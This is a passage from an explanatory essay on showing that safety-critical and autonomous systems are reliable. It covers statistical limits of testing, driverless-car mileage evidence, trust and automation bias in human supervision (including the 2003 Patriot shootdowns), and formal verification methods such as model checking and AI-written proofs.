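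Testing cannot rule out such joint failures when they are rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so joint failures would occur roughly once in ten billion hours if the versions were independent. Even if joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not show one. An experiment can therefore show that versions of mediocre reliability are not independent, but it cannot show that extremely reliable versions are independent.

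In the experiments that Littlewood cites, a system that voted among several versions was more reliable than a single version. But the size of the improvement in any particular case is unknown, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

### What a clean record predicts

The calculations so far use only test results. A Bayesian calculation also uses what people believed beforehand. It gives each possible failure rate a starting probability, called a prior, and adjusts these probabilities as results come in.

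In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this approach to work out what someone who initially knew almost nothing about a system could predict from a run without failures. If all failure rates are equally plausible beforehand, the chance that a system survives another s hours after t hours without failing is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 99% chance of running for another ten. To reduce the chance of failure over the next ten hours to one in a billion, it would have to run for ten billion hours without failing.

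The 50% figure depends on the prior used to represent ignorance. Another common prior, which gives more weight to low failure rates, raises the chance of surviving a further t hours to about 71%. The increase makes no practical difference for an airliner.

Engineers usually know more than this. They know how carefully a team worked, or they may have a mathematical proof about part of the program. But it is hard to turn such knowledge into a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could say how likely the rate is to fall between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and several colleagues developed from about 2010, requires only one or two beliefs from the assessor, such as a 90% chance that the software has no fault that could cause the failure in question. The calculation then uses the prior least favourable to the system that is consistent with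 those beliefs.

Let θ be the assessor's prior probability that there is no such fault, and suppose that the system then runs for t hours without failing. How confident can the assessor be that its failure rate is no higher than r? The least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability just above r, because a system with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the test. The assessor's confidence is then at least

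θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e⁻ʳᵗ).

Finding the least favourable prior for a forecast of the next t hours works similarly. Some results are below.

| Prior chance of no fault | Minimum chance of surviving another t hours after t clean hours | Clean hours for 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁴ | Clean years for 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 51,000 | 590,000 |
| 50% | 83% | 29,000 | 340,000 |
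| 75% | 93% | 18,000 | 210,000 |
| 90% | 97% | 7,500 | 85,000 |

Confidence here means the probability that the claim is true. It meant something slightly different for the 3/r bound, but the comparison is still useful. A 90% prior belief in the claim reduces the testing to about a quarter of 3/r. For a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten copies tested in parallel could finish in a month. For 10⁻⁹, the test is still impossible, so the assessor would need to be almost 95% sure before testing began. A 50% prior belief improves the forecast considerably but hardly shortens the test. With a 10% prior belief, the test is longer than 3/r, because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor has not specified.

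It is also unclear where a strong prior belief would come from for a complicated autonomous system. Littlewood thought that nobody would believe a claim that complex software was perfect. But he saw a possible way round this for systems with a simple backup, such as the reactor shutdown system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. The main protection system there has 100,000 lines of code, and its backup is much simpler and uses no software.

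Suppose the main system fails on one in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any flaw. Even if a flawed backup always fails when the main system does, the chance that both fail on a given demand is only 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. To support the main system's figure with 99% confidence, testers would need about 46,000 demands without a failure, compared with 4.6 million to support the combined figure directly.

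The calculation assumes that a flaw in the backup is unrelated to failures of the main system. This is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently, though a shared misunderstanding of how the reactor behaves could still affect both systems. The 1% figure also has to come from a source other than testing, such as a proof.

### Driverless cars in 2016 and 2026

The same arithmetic became well known through driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, estimated how much driving it would take to show how reliably the cars avoid deaths and injuries. The answer ran to hundreds of millions of miles, and for some claims to hundreds of billions. In one of the calculations, described in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death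 to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/r bound gives the same figure when r is the number of deaths per mile instead of failures per hour.

Kalra and Paddock expected existing fleets to need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles to support a reliability claim. No developer had then recorded more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock in Automotive Fleet.

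By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is about 200 times the 2016 record and close to the 275 million miles in RAND's example. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it counts together with serious injuries.

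The evidence is much better for more common crashes. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent than with human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 of these crashes per million miles, so less than a million miles without one would have been enough to show an improvement.

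*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, whereas human drivers often reported nothing, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

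None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence about the risk of death. At the human rate in their data, about one fatal crash would be expected in 50 million miles, and the chance of none would be roughly one in three. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six fatal crashes, so a clear answer on deaths may come soon.

The choice of human drivers for comparison can matter more than the number of miles driven. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure to the streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes by its own figures and about 76% fewer by the IIHS data. Part of the reason is that driverless cars often have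 nobody inside to be hurt, as was the case for about half of those in the 64 crashes.

The mileage also covers many versions of the software. If every update counts as a new program, as Littlewood's cautious rule requires, the current version has driven far fewer than 271 million miles. Waymo combines the versions because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable if the updates are mostly small improvements, which is an extra assumption. The record also covers only certain cities, with almost no snow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

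Kalra and Paddock mainly warned that developers could not drive self-driving cars enough miles to demonstrate their reliability before releasing them to the public. Waymo hasn't disproved this, since it collected most of its miles in a taxi service already open to the public.

### Which claims testing can support

The reliability of some software is much easier to measure than that of a driverless car. Ashmore, a British defence researcher, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers should measure reliability wherever they can, because assuming a number can mislead them.

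In one of his examples, a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and the backup 10⁻². If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, which is ten times the rate for C. Engineers often assume that the program practically never fails, so they would try to improve C when the program and its backup are the weaker part of the system.

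To claim with 99% confidence that a system's chance of failure per use is at most one in a million, testers need 4.61 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a single core would finish in about four hours. Some programs are small enough to test completely. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values has 134 million possible inputs, and Ashmore calculated that a modest 32-core computer could run them all within a day. For a monitor that shuts a machine down in dangerous conditions, testers may be able to try every dangerous input, even if they cannot try every safe one.

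Ashmore doesn't think this method works for all software. Testers need an automatic way to recognise a correct answer, and their tests must reflect actual use. The method also doesn't detect mistakes in the requirements. For software that runs continuously, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, or more than 500 years, which he considers barely plausible.

Butler and Finelli saw only two options for the strictest requirements: accept a less demanding requirement or stop trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment. The experts who assessed the protection software at Sizewell B took the first option. They concluded that the evidence supported a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the planned limit of one in 10,000. After re-examining the safety of the whole plant, they found the less demanding limit sufficient.

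Civil aviation's software guidelines of 1992 set no numerical limit, on the grounds that no available method could give enough confidence in one, and prescribed good development practices instead. Littlewood found no evidence that such practices are enough to guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. He accepted, though, that recent airliners had since proved as safe in service as claimed, so a system can be extremely reliable even if nobody could have shown it beforehand.

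The third premise is therefore strong for rare catastrophes but weak for ordinary mission success. If users can accept a 10% chance that a mission will fail, 29 missions in a row without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system meets that standard. A supply vehicle whose trips last an hour could complete them in a few days. A probe that must work for ten years would need 290 years of running to meet the same standard, which a hundred simulated copies could complete in about three years if the simulation were accurate.

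Both kinds of requirement can apply to one machine. Testers might show within weeks that a combat vehicle usually reaches its destination, but showing that it will fire on the wrong people less than once in a billion hours would take impractically long.

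## Trust, reliance and human supervision

An officer who sends a combat vehicle into action depends on it in ways that tests cannot fully check. People usually call this trust, but they use the word for several things: a good opinion of the machine, a willingness to depend on it, the act of depending on it, and the qualities that make it dependable. Evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

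### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people who work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees won't risk telling him about problems because they can predict how he will react.

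Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and trust is only one of its causes. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it and use it anyway because the workload is heavy. The older definition of trust as willingness is more useful for decisions about untested systems because it takes account of the stakes, and someone who thinks well of a machine may still be unwilling to risk lives on it.

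Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of the person judging it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well, dependably avoids doing harm, and is dependably used correctly by the people it is meant to work with. Because of the last condition, a machine that would work perfectly with an ideal operator may still be untrustworthy. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to act immediately after hours of boredom.

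Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. If a vehicle makes far more errors at night than by day, an operator whose trust reflects its average performance will overtrust it at night and distrust it by day. Lee and See therefore want trust to vary with the task and the situation, and to change a lot when the machine's abilities do.

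### A soldier, a crew and a commander

Suppose a soldier is ordered to ride in a driverless truck that she thinks is unsafe. She relies on it completely but does not trust it. Mayer and colleagues point out that people may cooperate without trust if they have no alternative, or if someone powerful would punish the other party for letting them down. The threat of punishment reduces the risk of cooperating, whereas the soldier faces the same risk as before and has no choice about taking it. Her presence in the truck is no evidence that it is safe, and when soldiers are ordered to ride, their hours of use measure obedience rather than trust.

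Attitudes and behaviour also diverge when people are free to choose. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject help from the automated aids. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite pattern in a study across several cultures. Participants said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from people, but they changed their own judgements about as much after either. A questionnaire about trust may therefore be a poor guide to what a crew will do.

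It makes little sense for developers to aim for more trust as an end in itself, because people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy. Everett and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from what people perceive, and note that people form impressions of character from minimal cues, often automatically. For example, a crew that has grown fond of a machine may mistakenly trust it despite a serious hidden fault. A pleasant voice might increase their trust without fixing the fault.

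Tate describes how American Airlines tried to build trust in the Boeing 737 Max when it brought the aircraft back into service. The airline publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This might reasonably reassure a passenger a little, since it suggests that insiders believed in the aircraft. Tate considers it irrelevant to regulators, who needed evidence about the aircraft itself.

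A commander who knows nothing about a machine's software might still rely on it because he trusts its developers, whom he has dealt with for years and found honest and careful. This case fits well with the account in *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which suggests that to trust people is to let them look after something one values, with some discretion about how they do it. People with good will can still use that discretion badly. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may mean well but has gone beyond what the parents entrusted.

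People mostly pick up such limits from unspoken cues. A developer has to build them into the machine, and even an honest developer can get them wrong. The Patriot's programmers presumably meant well when they put the more accurate time routine into only some of the places that needed it. A commander who trusts the firm has reason to believe its account of what it tested, but that trust gives him no information about faults the firm has not found.

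### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is a kind of reliance but not mere reliance. Baier argues that trusting people also means relying on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his concern for them. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may still have to shop there, and may count on a new security guard to deter the poisoner.

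*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues on similar grounds that nobody can trust an AI system. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in such a system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system has no good will toward them and cannot be held responsible, so it can fail them without betraying them. On some theories, rationally predicting that another party will do what is expected counts as trust, whatever that party's motive. Ryan replies that this is just reliance. Ryan also has a practical worry, that describing machines as trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use them.

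Everett and colleagues point out that people do treat AI as something they can trust. In one study, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This doesn't refute Ryan, who would call such trust misplaced.

A better reply is that the argument still holds without the word "trust". If soldiers can only rely on a machine, they still need a good reason to do so. Tests still cover a tiny part of the state space, and missions still differ from tests. None of these premises involves good will. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) similarly treats reliance as the basic relation, which should rest on the system's objective capabilities. Trust is then how far someone relies on a system without spending effort on monitoring it. This is close to what engineers usually mean by trust, and it can apply to a machine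 that has no motives.

Ryan's point about responsibility still holds when the vocabulary changes. If a weapon kills the wrong people, saying that the machine betrayed its crew draws attention away from the officer who sent it and the company that sold it.

According to *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 papers on autonomous weapons, reliability and predictability are enough if one sees such a weapon as a tool, but a moral agent has to meet a higher standard. Even for a tool, though, testers already lack the time to demonstrate the reliability that a weapon needs.

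### What makes a basis for reliance principled

A reason can persuade people to rely on a system without being a good reason. "Principled" has no standard meaning in this field, so the definition below is only a working one. A basis for relying on a system is principled to the extent that:

1. the evidence bears on the claim that people need to rely on;
2. the evidence would probably have been different if the system had been unfit;
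3. the limits within which the evidence applies are explicit;
4. people outside the project can check it.

Evidence must bear on the claim it is used to support, a requirement that is easy to overlook. An armed vehicle's record of arriving on time supports the claim that it will keep doing so, but it is weak evidence about whom the vehicle will shoot.

How much a successful test should raise confidence in a system depends on how often an unfit system would also pass. Suppose an assessor thinks a system is equally likely to be fit or unfit. If a fit system would pass a rehearsed demonstration 95% of the time and an unfit one 90% of the time, a success raises the probability of fitness only from 50% to 51%. If an unfit system would pass only 5% of the time, a success would raise it to 95%. The crew's fondness for their machine is also weak evidence of fitness, because they would probably like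 it just as much if the hidden fault were worse.

When limits are vague, as in the Army's 1991 warning about long Patriot run times, users cannot tell when they have gone beyond them.

Outside checking matters because developers want to sell the system and commanders may want to use it soon. If the weapon is secret, testers from another organisation could check it, provided they have the necessary clearance and access to the data.

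The commander's trust in the developer fits this definition only moderately well. A firm's honesty affects whether its reports are accurate, and outsiders can examine its past work. But a careful firm may still build an unfit system, especially if it has never built a similar one.

Principled evidence can also be insufficient. Sound evidence that a weapon fails once in 1,000 hours does not justify using it where the limit is one failure in a billion hours. According to Tate, the confidence required depends on the possible risks and benefits, and evidence justifies a given level of confidence only in a particular context. He adds that a commander needs justified confidence that the system is fit for the mission, while an operator needs to know when to rely on it.

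### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Weaker evidence about the machine might be acceptable if a person could catch its mistakes. If the machine makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and its supervisor catches 99% of them, one error gets through every million hours. To reduce that to one in a billion hours, the supervisor could miss only one error in 100,000. Any claim about how reliably the supervisor catches errors therefore needs evidence too.

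During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three men aboard. Both batteries had human supervisors, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains why they did not prevent the shootdowns. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's later study of the incidents.

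In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an engagement, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Scuds.

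Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came to trust the automatic mode. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. The 1991 record was a poor basis for this trust because it mainly concerned Scuds, and even an unfit system might well have got through one short war without hitting a friendly aircraft.

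In the first shootdown of 2003, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. No launcher could then fire until someone returned it to ready.

Radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired an interceptor. Near the target's predicted position, the interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and picked up the F-18.

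Because of the extra safeguard, a routine preparation triggered the launch. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, which Hawley regards as hindsight. He puts more blame on the Army, which had taught crews to trust the system without question, and on an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

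*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more emphasis on how the military acquires software. It counts the 2003 shootdowns among four cases in which decisions by procurement officials and contractors were central, though it accepts that human error also played a part. The two explanations are compatible, because the lack of intermediate settings was a design decision that training could not have changed, but better training could have made crews more careful with the automatic mode.

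After the second shootdown, the Air Force ordered that Patriot batteries could fire, even in self-defence, only with its specific approval. Hawley considers that this took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives. The Army also changed its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still reported similar incidents in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

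### Experiments on over-reliance

Hawley's account concerns one weapon and draws heavily on his own experience, but people also rely too much on machines in very different work. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that interfaces contribute to this bias even among highly trained pilots.

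*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured the effect in 27 radiologists, who classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

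Training people about AI does not necessarily stop them from over-relying on it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

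Good supervisors are also hard to identify in advance. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See cite, people watched for failures in an automated system whose reliability stayed constant. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested that they were complacent about automation detected more of the failures than the less complacent people did (53.4% against 18.7%), but still missed almost half. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

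These percentages would not apply directly to a weapon or a spacecraft. The doctors had about 12 minutes for each case, far longer than a Patriot crew may have. They also received wrong advice much more often than users of a finished product should, and frequent errors ought to make people suspicious. A supervisor whose machine makes one error a year has little reason to expect the next one and little practice in dealing with it.

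### When a supervisor can help

Supervision works best when the person has enough time, a source of information other than the machine, and a safe way to stop it. Someone watching a slow supply vehicle on a camera may have all three. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time, and much of what they know comes from the system they are supposed to check. Closer supervision can make things worse. Hawley notes that operators who insist on controlling each engagement may be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once.

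Requiring a human to remain in control does not create these conditions. American air defence systems had operated under such a requirement for about 20 years when Hawley wrote, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience people sometimes treated it as met if anyone was sitting at the console. Better training on difficult cases can help, as can displays that show how the system reached its conclusion, if they help the operator judge more accurately how far to trust it.

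Testers could measure how well supervisors catch errors by inserting some into exercises. If crews caught 299 in a row, testers could be 95% confident that crews miss fewer than 1% of errors of that kind under those conditions. But people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but did not improve detection in ordinary clinical use. To get a realistic figure for a weapon crew, testers would have to insert the errors without warning during routine duty and make sure that a missed error could not launch a real missile.

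## Proof that software meets its specification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property in every case the model covers. It aims to rule out errors that a supervisor might miss and that tests would take too long to find.

A proof covers untested cases by using a property they all share. Suppose a program computes n² + n for a whole number n, and the result must always be even. A tester could try a billion values of n and still not be certain about the next one. But n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so the result is even for every n. This holds however often each n comes up, so the proof doesn't require knowing the operational profile.

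### Listing every state

Model checking is the most automatic kind of proof, because the model checker itself explores every state a mathematical model can reach. It is especially useful for software that runs several tasks at once.

Suppose tasks A and B on a probe each need the camera and the data recorder, and the two tasks cannot hold the same device at once. A takes the camera first and B takes the recorder first. A task that has both devices does its work and then releases them together. Each task can hold nothing, its first device or both, which makes nine combinations. Three are impossible because both tasks would hold the same device. The other six are below.

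| State | A holds | B holds | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | 2, 3 |
| 2 | camera | nothing | 4, 6 |
| 3 | nothing | recorder | 5, 6 |
| 4 | both | nothing | 1 |
| 5 | nothing | both | 1 |
| 6 | camera | recorder | none |

In state 6, A waits for the recorder and B waits for the camera, so neither can continue. This is called a deadlock. The model checker starts at state 1, follows every possible step and reports the route 1, 2, 6. If the programmers change B so that it also takes the camera first, the checker finds five reachable states and no deadlock, which proves that these two tasks cannot deadlock over these two devices.

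A tester would see the original deadlock only if one task happened to take its first device just after the other took its own. If this has to happen within a microsecond, it may never occur in months of testing. The model checker tries every order of events, however unlikely.

The drawback is that the number of states grows very fast. Twenty tasks with three positions each have about 3.5 billion combinations, before counting any data. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes how researchers cope by leaving out details, skipping orderings that provably lead to the same result, or representing large sets of states by a single formula. These techniques have helped a great deal, but none removes the problem. A model that leaves out details may also raise false alarms, and if engineers simplify it carelessly, it may hide real errors.

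### Proofs about unlimited numbers of states

In theorem proving, a person or a computer writes a logical argument, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The argument can cover infinitely many states.

For example, suppose a counter starts at 0, the program adds 2 or 4 to it in each cycle depending on the inputs, and the counter must never equal 7. The proof relies on a stronger property, that the counter is always even. It starts even, and adding 2 or 4 keeps it even, so it can never reach 7. The stronger property is needed because the requirement alone doesn't rule out a counter at 5, which the next cycle could take to 7.

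An invariant is a property that every step preserves, such as evenness here. If it also holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps. Finding a suitable invariant is usually hard, but checking one is mechanical.

For real software, these proofs become very long. The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed the first proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, that proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C code, left out the start-up and assembly code, and would have filled about 3,500 printed pages. Donaldson cites the seL4 team's report that re-proving the system after adding one feature took about a person-year.

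### Bounds on a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers come from training, so it has no readable rules to reason about. Engineers can still try to prove that its output stays within limits for every input in a region, such as every distance between 500 and 600 metres. Such a proof would cover the middle of a range, where Wan and Wang found failures that tests at the extremes had missed.

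For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, between 0 and 1. Two units compute 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is their sum, and the specification requires it to stay below 1.5. Each unit gives a result between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it ignores the fact that the two units cannot both reach 1 for the same x.

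A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the region. When x is at most 0.5, the first unit gives zero and the output is at most 1. When x is at least 0.5, the second unit gives zero and the output is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

Each further unit can double the number of cases, so a network of 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most of these without examining them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed this in *Reluplex* (2017) with networks of 300 units designed for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that particular networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed.

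By 2024 the yearly competition for neural network verification tools included image networks with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But each proof usually covered only a tiny range of inputs. A typical proof shows that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel of one photograph changes by no more than a small amount. It doesn't cover the next photograph, and nobody knows how to define mathematically the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Collision avoidance suits the method much better because a handful of physical quantities describe each encounter.

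### The Remote Agent deadlock

Model checking had an unusually clear trial on Remote Agent, the experimental NASA software that briefly controlled the Deep Space One probe in 1999. Two years before the flight, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues model-checked part of the software's Executive, the component that carries out plans by running many tasks at once, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

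They focused on a table in which tasks lock the conditions they depend on, such as a camera being switched on. From about 3,000 lines of code they made a 500-line model with only a few tasks. They then specified that a task must release all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must stop. For each version of the model, the model checker searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most about 20 seconds. Building the model took 12 person-weeks.

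The work revealed five errors. Four broke the requirements, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

One of the errors was in a task that monitored the spacecraft for changes and slept when there were none. Before sleeping, it read a counter to see whether anything had happened since its last check. If an event arrived after the task had read the counter but before it was asleep, the task went to sleep without responding to it. Havelund and colleagues suggested forbidding any interruption between reading the counter and going to sleep.

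Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. The next morning, with 70% of the experiment's objectives achieved, the Executive stopped because two of its tasks were deadlocked. One task had checked for a signal and then gone to sleep, missing the signal when it arrived between those two steps. The task that should have woken it was waiting for a signal from the sleeping task. Programmers had made the same mistake in another part of the code. The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground.

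Engineers found the cause that afternoon and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on the Friday. They also wrote a correction, but the mission team chose not to send it to the probe because it had been tested too little and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

The model-checking researchers then tried to find the error over a weekend, knowing little about it except that it involved communication between the planner and the Executive. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday it gave them to a second group without saying where the error might be, and by Sunday morning the second group had built a small model in which the checker found the deadlock. The researchers had modelled only part of the program, and the checker confirmed an error that members of both groups suspected because they recognised the pattern from 1997.

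Nobody had checked the faulty code before the flight because the programmers wrote it after the 1997 project had ended, and that project was meant to evaluate the method, not to approve the software. Freed and colleagues report a follow-up study's conclusion that tools that automated more of the work would have made model checking less laborious and very likely allowed the team to catch the error before the flight. This is plausible, since most of the effort in 1997 went into translating code by hand, but someone would still have had to decide to check the new code.

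### The Mars rover experiment

NASA researchers later compared several methods on the same kind of software. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, used the program that carries out plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover. Four pairs of people searched it for errors, each with a different method:

- ordinary testing;
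- model checking;
- runtime analysis, which watches a program run and can infer that, for example, two tasks might deadlock even if they did not do so this time;
- static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

Each pair had 16 hours to examine each of three successive versions. The researchers had put ten errors from the program's development history back into the code. Four were deadlocks, five affected how the rover carried out plans, and one was a data race, in which several tasks use a variable at once and at least one changes it.

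Model checking found more of these errors than testing did in every category, which surprised the researchers. Runtime analysis also did better than testing overall and was the best method for finding errors in carrying out plans. Brat and colleagues' results for individual timing errors are below.

| Error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data race | missed | found in all three versions | found in the last version |
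| Deadlock 1 | missed | found | found |
| Deadlock 2 | missed | missed | found |
| Deadlock 3 | found | found | found |

The results were different for errors that nobody had planted. The participants reported 18 of these, possibly with some duplicates. The model-checking pair found only two, and the other pairs also found both. Brat and colleagues left these errors out of their comparison because they could not classify them properly, but the results are a reason not to rank the methods on the planted errors alone.

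The static analysis tool could not read the Java version of the program, so the pair using it worked on a C version and looked for different errors. The runs usually took about eight hours and produced so many warnings that the pair overlooked some obvious faults. But while reading the code to sort the warnings, they noticed four errors of a kind the tool was not designed to find.

Two people used each method, so individual skill could easily have affected the results, and one of the people using model checking had helped develop the tool. The safest conclusion is that the methods find different errors. NASA later combined two of the methods for K9. A model checker generated every possible plan up to a certain size, and runtime analysis checked how the software carried out each plan. Freed and colleagues considered the combination very effective.

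### Proofs written by AI

For decades the main obstacle to larger proofs was the labour of writing them, and AI has removed much of that labour. Donaldson, who had turned from formal methods to testing because proofs were so hard to scale up, thinks the leading language models of late 2025 brought a sudden, large improvement.

Language models are well suited to this work because a proof checker rejects any invariant or proof they propose that contains a wrong step, and the model can then try again. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the proofs of 4,257 statements from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that share memory, and asked a general-purpose coding agent to write new ones. The agent proved them all in about 380 hours of model time, 79% at the first attempt. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the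 statements in their own, mostly easier, benchmarks. It helped the agent considerably that people had already stated the Iris results and knew they were provable.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to prove that a whole operating-system kernel, xv6, meets its specification. Their proof covers the machine code running on eight processor cores, including interrupts and power failures. It revealed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. The table compares this work with two famous earlier projects. The line counts for the CompCert compiler come from Donaldson, and the effort figures for both earlier projects come from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

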